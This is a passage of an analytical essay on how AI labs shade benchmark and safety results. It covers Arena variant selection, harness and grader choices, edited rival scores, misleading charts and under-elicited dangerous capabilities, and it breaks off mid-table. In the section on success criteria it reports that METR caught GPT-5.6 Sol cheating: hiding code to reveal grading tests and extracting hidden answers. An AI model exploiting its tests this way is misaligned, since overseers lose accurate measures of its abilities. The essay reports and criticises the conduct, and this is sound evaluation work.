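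where β is the variants' true rating and *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants.

We can convert this into rating points on Arena, the vote-based leaderboard. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. After 1,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore be about 22 points too high:

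| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

These figures ignore ties and treat the opponents' ratings as known.

Real variants differ in quality, which makes selection more useful and less misleading. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is 11, the best of 27 will score about 37 points above the average variant. About 24 of those points are real and 13 are luck. A lab that releases this variant has chosen a better model, at least as judged by Arena's voters, but the model's score is inflated.

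Selecting the best of several variants usually inflates scores less on a fixed benchmark than on Arena, where even identical models face different voters. Variants tested on a fixed benchmark all answer the same questions, so chance affects their scores in largely the same way. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead must be to stay statistically significant if the developer secretly tried several variants. In their scenarios, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are.

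Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. They examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on fixed tests. On its first version, the top claim was a lead of 2.61 standard errors. In their simplest calculation, this lead would remain significant if the developer had tried 13 to 17 variants, but not if it had tried 27. They don't suggest that it tried any. Selection was rarely the main problem on this leaderboard, because 391 of 394 leads over a neighboring model were too small to be significant even without it.

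### The evidence from Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for selection on Arena itself, then called Chatbot Arena. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves unreleased models out of its public data, so they also collected 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify their makers.

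Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can read images had another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and the short period happened to include a major Meta launch. The researchers never saw the private scores, so they showed that Meta could have picked a lucky variant, but not that it did.

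Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than competitors' models. Working there gave them an obvious interest in the result, but also access that most researchers don't have.

They used this access to submit two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. A lab allowed to keep the higher score would therefore have gained several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and chance alone would rarely produce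 a 38-point gap.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more variants. In the main text of their revised paper, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box still lists a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. In another simulation, a developer with slightly weaker models overtakes a stronger competitor by testing several and publishing the best, while the competitor submits only one.

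Arena gives developers data as well as a score, because their models receive the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. This is partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 22% for xAI and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Testing more private variants also brings a developer more questions.

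These questions are useful for preparation, because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 turned up again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but with different shares from Arena, and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
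|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This is very close to the benchmark-specific tuning in Chen and colleagues' game, since the win rate more than doubled while general knowledge didn't improve. But a language model judged the answers, not human visitors. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but less so for models trained on Arena data, which may have learned to give answers that the automated judge scores more highly than people would.

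Finally, Singh and colleagues criticize how Arena retires models. It had officially retired 47, but they found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243. Arena calculates ratings from chains of comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C, then A is probably better than C, even if the two are never compared directly. This reasoning becomes unreliable if Arena retires B and visitors later start asking about different things. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed how the others ranked.

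### Arena's reply and later changes

Arena disputed much of this. It said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test. By its count, it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automated judge, so gains on it don't show what would happen on Arena.

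The two sides disagreed most about the size of the inflation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, objects that the original simulation drew random numbers with an arbitrary spread, and says Singh and colleagues confused luck with the legitimate choice of a better model. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, which ignores ties. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would need a spread of about 27 points between their scores, far more than luck would produce with a few thousand votes. Arena's number is therefore the better estimate of the effect of luck alone. But 11 points can still move a model up a few places. In Cohere's experiment, four other models fell within a gap of 17 points.

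Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison considered this irrelevant, since a developer can see all the scores before deciding which model to release. He added that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information about how well the developer is doing.

Arena's better defense is that it keeps collecting votes after the release. Suppose that the best of 27 variants has 1,000 votes and a score that is 22 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones, the inflation falls to about 7 points. If it discards the old votes, the inflation disappears. Arena promised in its reply that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*,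 Arena marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". The policy doesn't specify how many are enough or what happens to the old ones. Arena can leave out old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onward, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a public record of changes that it began in July 2025.

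Arena has adopted one of Singh and colleagues' five main recommendations in full:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Arena shares private variants' scores only with the developer, which can withdraw a variant |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No cap beyond what Arena's system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
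| Choose the battles that reduce uncertainty the most | Public models usually have equal odds of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every retired model | Public list |

The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published by LMArena, as Arena was called for a time. Arena's sampling rules have also changed slightly. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned showing new and leading models more often, but the current version doesn't.

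Private testing is a large part of Arena's work. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public models. Developers benefit from these tests because they learn which variant people prefer before committing to it. Publishing the losing scores after launch would preserve most of that benefit, but would also show competitors what a developer had been working on.

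### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a selected entry is Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025. It ranked second on Arena, and 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, who didn't think it was that good. The model on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one that people could download. Meta's launch announcement described it as an experimental chat version, but anyone who saw only the leaderboard would have taken the score for the public model's.

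A few days later, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta had interpreted its policy in a way Arena didn't expect, and that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". TechCrunch reported at the time that the public version ranked 32nd.

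Most of this fall must reflect a real difference between the two models rather than luck. In Cohere's experiments, ten places corresponded to about 38 points. At that rate, 30 places would be more than 100 points, while picking the luckiest of 27 equally good variants gains about 22. Arena's visitors did prefer the experimental version, and its score was probably a fair measure of how much they liked it. The score misled people because it belonged to a model they couldn't use.

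Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions from other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said that this was untrue and that Meta would never do it. The Arena case doesn't contradict him, because a developer can tune a model to be chatty, or pick the most popular of 27 variants, without training it on test questions.

Yann LeCun made his remark about different models for different benchmarks to the Financial Times in January 2026, soon after leaving Meta, and also said that the results had been "fudged a little bit". His account suggests that Meta chose variants to suit its other published scores, not just its Arena score. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he didn't run the Llama team, and by then he was openly critical of Meta's approach to AI. Choosing variants doesn't require training on test data, so his account is compatible with Meta's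 denial that it did so.

Arena's current rules would exclude the experimental Maverick. A developer that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that Arena has the model it intends to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. But the rule covers only the model listed on the leaderboard, so a developer can still test 27 variants in private and release its favorite.

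## How do test settings and presentation tilt a lab's comparison with its rivals?

Test settings tilt a comparison when a lab gives its own model better conditions than its rivals' models get, and presentation tilts it when readers can't easily see the difference. A launch table usually mixes the lab's own runs with figures from rivals' announcements and public leaderboards, and these sources rarely use the same settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, has 40 rows of scores and 17 footnotes, several of which change what a row means.

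### The harness and the computing budget

Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both shifts are at least twice the 5.4-point lead that counts as significant between two models scoring around 75%, so a lab could create a convincing lead through its choice of harnesses alone. Epoch also found that the harness matters more for weaker models.

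A lab can also easily understate the performance of a rival's open model by accident, because testers often reach these models through a hosting company. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that some returned errors or cut answers short, which lowers a score if the tester counts those answers as wrong. One host never received the setting that controls how long a model reasons, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The hosts were noticeably worse at serving newer models, which are the most likely to appear in a launch table.

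The largest documented effect of a harness on a launch score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules players must work out as they play. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scores models on how efficiently they finish the games compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 7.8%.

OpenAI looked into Sol's score and reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two features from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's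 score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on a set of games that it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness (OpenAI's memory features) |
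|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so a bigger computing budget doesn't explain the difference between the columns. Even with no extra reasoning, Astra with OpenAI's memory features beat its best result on the standard harness by 34 points.

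OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Its table lists that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra on its own harness, with two settings changed to match real use, and that the changes don't specifically target this benchmark. It doesn't mention there that the other two models ran without those changes.

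ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It uses the standard harness to compare all models through the same minimal interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores, with labels.

OpenAI has a good case for its harness. Customers get a model that remembers its reasoning, so a test that erases the reasoning measures something few of them will use, but this is true of Sol as well. OpenAI had known since July that the same two features nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they helped as much on the private ones, Sol would have scored about 22%. That is only a rough guess, but it shows why OpenAI shouldn't have compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Astra was already far ahead on the standard harness, with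 62.7% to Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, so OpenAI gained little by printing a larger lead.

The mismatch misled people. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. It also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built, so 30.2% was not the most Opus 5 could do.

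### An earlier gap: o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored slightly over 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded, while Epoch AI put models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%. The comparison made o3 look more than ten times better than any other model.

Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got a much lower score. gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), a blog post on the discrepancy, concludes that this "doesn't mean OpenAI lied, per se". OpenAI later published a lower figure too, in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), where o3 scores 15.8% at high reasoning effort with only a Python tool.

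Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 25% to 15.8%. Even with only 200 problems per run, the gap would be more than two standard errors. The model, its computing budget, its tools and the set of problems could all have differed between the two tests, and each would be an innocent reason for the gap. But a reader in December couldn't have known how much of the 25% depended on conditions that customers wouldn't get.

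The first figure for o3 later made GPT-5's improvement look small. GPT-5 scored 26.3% in the August table, so anyone who remembered the o3 demonstration eight months earlier would have thought that OpenAI had improved by about one point. With both models measured the same way, the improvement was 10.5 points. By then OpenAI benefited from using the lower figure for o3, which is also the better baseline for judging GPT-5.

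### Which tasks count

OpenAI (2025) reported o3 and o4-mini scores on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks at launch, without naming the 23 it left out. It used 477 tasks again for GPT-5 in August, but listed the omitted ones.

The omission of 23 tasks could have decided which company was ahead. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the other 477, or about 357 fixed bugs. Anthropic, which was by then running all 500 tasks, had published a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. To stay ahead of Opus 4.1, it would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks. If those were as easy for it as the rest, it would have solved about 17.

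There is little sign that OpenAI chose the subset to win this comparison. It had settled on the 477 tasks in April, months before GPT-5 came out, and cited a technical problem that others also ran into. Anthropic left out 11 tasks when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses the 484 that work on Epoch's systems. The omission also doesn't affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models if they all ran the same subset.

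Treating 74.9% and 74.5% as a ranking would be the bigger mistake, because the 0.4-point gap is far smaller than the 5.4 points needed for significance, even before accounting for the missing tasks. OpenAI had also given GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI disclosed this and reported that the same prompt didn't help o3. When two models are this close, a choice that would otherwise be trivial can determine which comes first.

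### What counts as success

Whoever runs a test also has to decide what counts as passing a task. This was unusually hard for the evaluator METR in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's chance of completing it falls to 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested on the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

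| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a horizon this long.

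METR published all three numbers and called none of them robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models. A lab that wanted an impressive headline could have quoted 270 hours, 24 times the standard figure, and explained the scoring rule in a footnote. But that figure wouldn't be comparable with other models' horizons, because METR normally marks cheating as failure. Even the 11.3-hour figure isn't perfectly comparable, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

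Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's usefulness when nobody cheats. In a separate study, METR (2026) asked four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches, or proposed code changes, from five models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Claude. Many patches that passed the tests weren't good enough for the maintainers to accept. The study covers only 95 of the 500 tasks, but it gives reason to doubt that a model with a 75% score would save a company 75% of its work on such bugs.

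For tests with free-form answers, the lab may also have to choose the grader. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over several turns of conversation, using o3-mini as the grader because the default, GPT-4o, often made mistakes. It used the new grader for its own older models in the same table, so that comparison is fair. But any gap between GPT-5's 69.6% and another company's score from the old grader could partly reflect the change of grader.

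### The scores a lab prints for its rivals

A lab has less reason to check a rival's score than its own, and readers tend to check it less too. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that several scores, including some for Anthropic's models, had changed after publication.

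The most important change was in the scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. The score for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83% the next day. OpenAI has since restored the original 87.8%.

These figures all fit a test of 41 scored problems, each worth about 2.4 points. At 87.8%, Fable 5.1 solved four fewer problems than Astra, a gap that could easily be luck. At 78%, it solved eight fewer, which is a statistically significant gap. So for a few hours, while the announcement was getting much of its attention, the table appeared to show Astra clearly beating Anthropic's best model, which the original and final numbers don't support.

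OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that its edits were fixes meant to give the best estimate of each available model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found the late changes unsurprising because a lab is usually still adjusting the model version, the harness and the grading in the last days before a launch. That explains the changes to Astra's scores better than the changes to Fable 5.1's, since Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1, though OpenAI could still have switched to a different source or run for Fable 5.1's scores.

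The edits also went in both directions. OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, from 56.6% to 58.1%, and Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. It cut Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, then restored the original figure. TNW said the edits mostly favoured Astra, which is a fair description of the first round. However, OpenAI reversed the largest of those edits, and the HealthBench increases for Anthropic's models have remained. The record fits a hurried launch at least as well as a deliberate attempt to make rivals look worse.

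Most of the edits would hardly matter to a careful reader. Forlini reports that Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. OpenAI now gives the higher figure for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, and lists Fable 5.1 at 55.8% in the same row. A 2.1-point lead at that level would need more than 4,000 independent tasks to pass the usual significance test. For comparison, SWE-bench Verified has 500. Repeated runs and a task-by-task comparison would reduce the number needed, but an independent tester could easily get a result two points above or below OpenAI's even if nobody had shaded the results.

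Some rivals' scores depend on OpenAI's choices in ways that are harder to quantify. OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's reported score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol. It says this made little difference because both are fast. It also took Fable's ExploitGym scores from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, which probably raises them. These are reasonable solutions to practical problems, and OpenAI disclosed all of them, but few readers will adjust for them.

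A missing score can distort a comparison as much as a wrong one. OpenAI's table includes the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, with 67.0 for Astra, 68.1 for Opus 5 and a dash for Fable 5.1. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. Fable 5.1 came out two days before Astra, so its score may not have existed yet. OpenAI was also willing to publish the row even though it shows Astra behind Opus 5.

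### Which benchmarks appear

Astra trails a rival in that row and four others. It leads in 21 rows and ties in one, and in the remaining 13 of the table's 40 rows OpenAI gives no score for any other company's model. Astra trails by nearly eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and by 4.5 points on Artificial Analysis's general index. OpenAI therefore didn't report only its wins, but it could still have chosen which results to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which other tests it ran, so we can infer little about its share of wins across all tests from the share in the published table.

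Labs can also stop reporting a benchmark. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems in the original SWE-bench, and repeatedly used it in model launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) said the test had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on its problems, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

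OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, or 27.6% of a coding benchmark's tasks. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

Later scores make the audit more troubling. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which ran models on one shared harness, scored Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. If that covers all 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 with flawed tests. It might have written solutions that happened to satisfy overly strict tests, but it might also have remembered the official fixes. The audit also concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient, the kind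 METR's maintainers exposed.

OpenAI, which published its reasons for dropping the benchmark, may have done so because the test was broken or because a lab gains from retiring a test on which it can no longer stand out. Other organisations' decisions support the first explanation, since Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. Only OpenAI's incentives support the second. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.8 points, or four tasks, behind Opus 5 on Vals AI's list, so OpenAI had no embarrassing gap there to hide. Both motives could also apply, because a test that no longer separates the best models is useless for both research and marketing.

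SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 in one. The Center for AI Safety adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard and, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, runs every model on the same harness to keep the comparison fair. But OpenAI's table for Astra omits both benchmarks and includes other coding tests, such as DeepSWE and FrontierCode. Each change may have a good reason, but together they prevent readers from using OpenAI's launch tables to follow one coding benchmark from o3 through GPT-5 to Astra.

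### Charts

A chart can mislead even when every number on it is correct. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores with 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. PC Gamer pointed out that the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. At a glance, GPT-5 seemed far ahead of o3, when the real lead was less than six points.

A second chart showed how often the models deceived users during coding tasks. It listed GPT-5 at 50% and o3 at 47.4%, but o3's bar was taller, so GPT-5 looked more honest even though its printed rate was slightly higher.

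Carelessness is the more likely explanation. PC Gamer called the first error basic and joked that GPT-5 might have made the charts itself. The correct labels stood beside the faulty bars, so a deliberate trick would have been almost certain to fail, and OpenAI soon corrected the first chart. It would be harder to draw a conclusion from a cropped axis or a missing competitor, which designers also use for ordinary reasons. (Critics accused xAI of publishing misleading charts for its Grok 3 model earlier the same year.)

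However, both errors made GPT-5 look better. That could easily be chance, but there is also a reason to expect a bias. People preparing a launch will probably notice a chart that makes the new model look worse than the old one, and may not double-check one that shows what they hoped to see. Careless errors can therefore favour the lab on average, even if nobody intends them to.

### How a reasonable setting makes a misleading comparison

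The same bias can affect test settings. OpenAI investigated ARC Prize's harness because Sol scored lower than expected, and it found a real weakness and a sensible remedy. OpenAI did not have the same reason to question Opus 5's 30.2%, and its engineers know much less about which settings suit an Anthropic model.

Suppose two models would both score 75% when properly set up, but each test has a 50% chance of a hidden fault that lowers the score by six points. The lab finds and fixes every fault that affects its own model but doesn't investigate its rival's score. On average, it will publish 75% for itself and 72% for the rival. Each repair is legitimate, but the three-point lead exists only because the lab chose to investigate its own scores and not its rival's.

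Standard and tailored harnesses are both useful, but a comparison is unfair when one model gets a tailored harness and its rival gets the standard one. OpenAI avoided this in another part of the Astra launch, when it tested whether models cause harm while operating a computer. It ran its own and Anthropic's models in a generic harness and switched off extra protections that it normally gives its customers. This made Astra's raw score less representative of OpenAI's products, but it made the comparison with Anthropic's models fairer.

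## Are safety results shaded too, and in which direction?

Labs probably shade some safety results, but the direction depends on what they stand to gain. A higher capability score nearly always helps a lab, while a safety result can help or hurt it whether the result is high or low. A reader who suspects shading therefore can't assume every claim is too high.

The best-documented cases concern how much Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research. This is a safety question because a lab whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic features heavily here partly because it published estimates and let outsiders examine them, while critics can't check the estimates of labs that publish none.

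### Looking safe, staying below a threshold and looking powerful

Most labs want customers and officials to think their models are safe. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

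METR (2026) didn't think this evidence supported the conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but it accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but hadn't shown it. The miscounted answer looks like a mistake, but it again favoured the lab.

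A lab may also want to stay below a safety threshold, since crossing one can require it to add safeguards or delay a release. In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but didn't yet double its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

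The third incentive works in the opposite direction. A lab can gain by announcing that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, because customers and investors will pay for a powerful model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, but published it as a sign that work was accelerating.

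Outsiders have also questioned Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that the model was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

Anthropic's June figure of "eight times", which refers to the amount of code, is compatible with its August figure of "less than two". Under one standard economic formula, if coding has half the weight in research and nothing else speeds up, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding's weight is one third, output only doubles. Both results assume that each line of code is as useful as before, which Anthropic doubts.

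Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more each Anthropic researcher was getting done. Assuming the code was as good as before, he found more than a twofold increase from coding agents alone in every model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output won't necessarily make a company improve its models twice as fast, because researchers may still have to wait for computing time or run out of good ideas.

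### How a dangerous capability can look small

A lab can report a low result on a dangerous-capability test without writing anything false. The simplest way is weak elicitation, which means making too little effort to find out what a model can do. Suppose a lab will call a model dangerous if it completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success. With one attempt per task, the model will score about 20%. With four independent attempts it will score about 59%, and with ten about 89%. The one-attempt score is accurate, but it understates what a criminal who keeps trying could do with the model.

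Reasoning effort also affects scores. Raising it from low to maximum more than tripled Astra's score on ARC Prize's standard harness. If the games had tested hacking ability, a lab could have truthfully published either the low-effort or the maximum-effort score.

An honest lab is also likely to under-elicit dangerous abilities. OpenAI looked for faults in ARC Prize's harness because Sol's score had disappointed it. A lab has much less reason to investigate a low score on a weapons test, because it hoped for a low score. The habit of investigating disappointing scores can therefore inflate results for useful abilities and deflate them for dangerous ones. Partly for this reason, the STREAM reporting standard asks labs to describe how they tried to draw out a model's abilities.

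An easy test can hide progress. If one model scores 96% and the next scores 98%, the lab can honestly report little change, although the second model may be far more capable at harder tasks. Anthropic was right to disclose that its tests were saturating, but a test that no longer registers improvement can't support a claim that a model remains below a threshold.

The test may also measure the wrong event. METR criticised Anthropic's February argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A lab could show that its model can't replace a researcher and still miss that each researcher now works much faster.

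Vague thresholds leave room for interpretation after the results come in. If a lab promises to act when AI causes a "sustained" doubling of its pace, it still has to decide how many months count as sustained, which period to compare with, and how much of the change to credit to AI. A lab that makes these decisions after seeing the data can usually find reasonable answers that put it below the threshold.

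Finally, the conclusion may rest on judgement. If a lab asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all 20 say no, up to 14% of similar employees could still say yes, at 95% confidence. All 20 could also be wrong, since METR's earlier research found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Employees may also know which answer would be inconvenient for the lab, which could influence what they say.

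### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most closely examined threshold claim comes from the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its development pace attributable to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the card gave the speedup as 1.5 times or more.

About six weeks later, on November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a figure of about two. The assessment took 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

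This fell slightly short of a full embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a lab with access to its models, data and staff. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark part of its evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite index of model capability. The results vary a good deal with the method:

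| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
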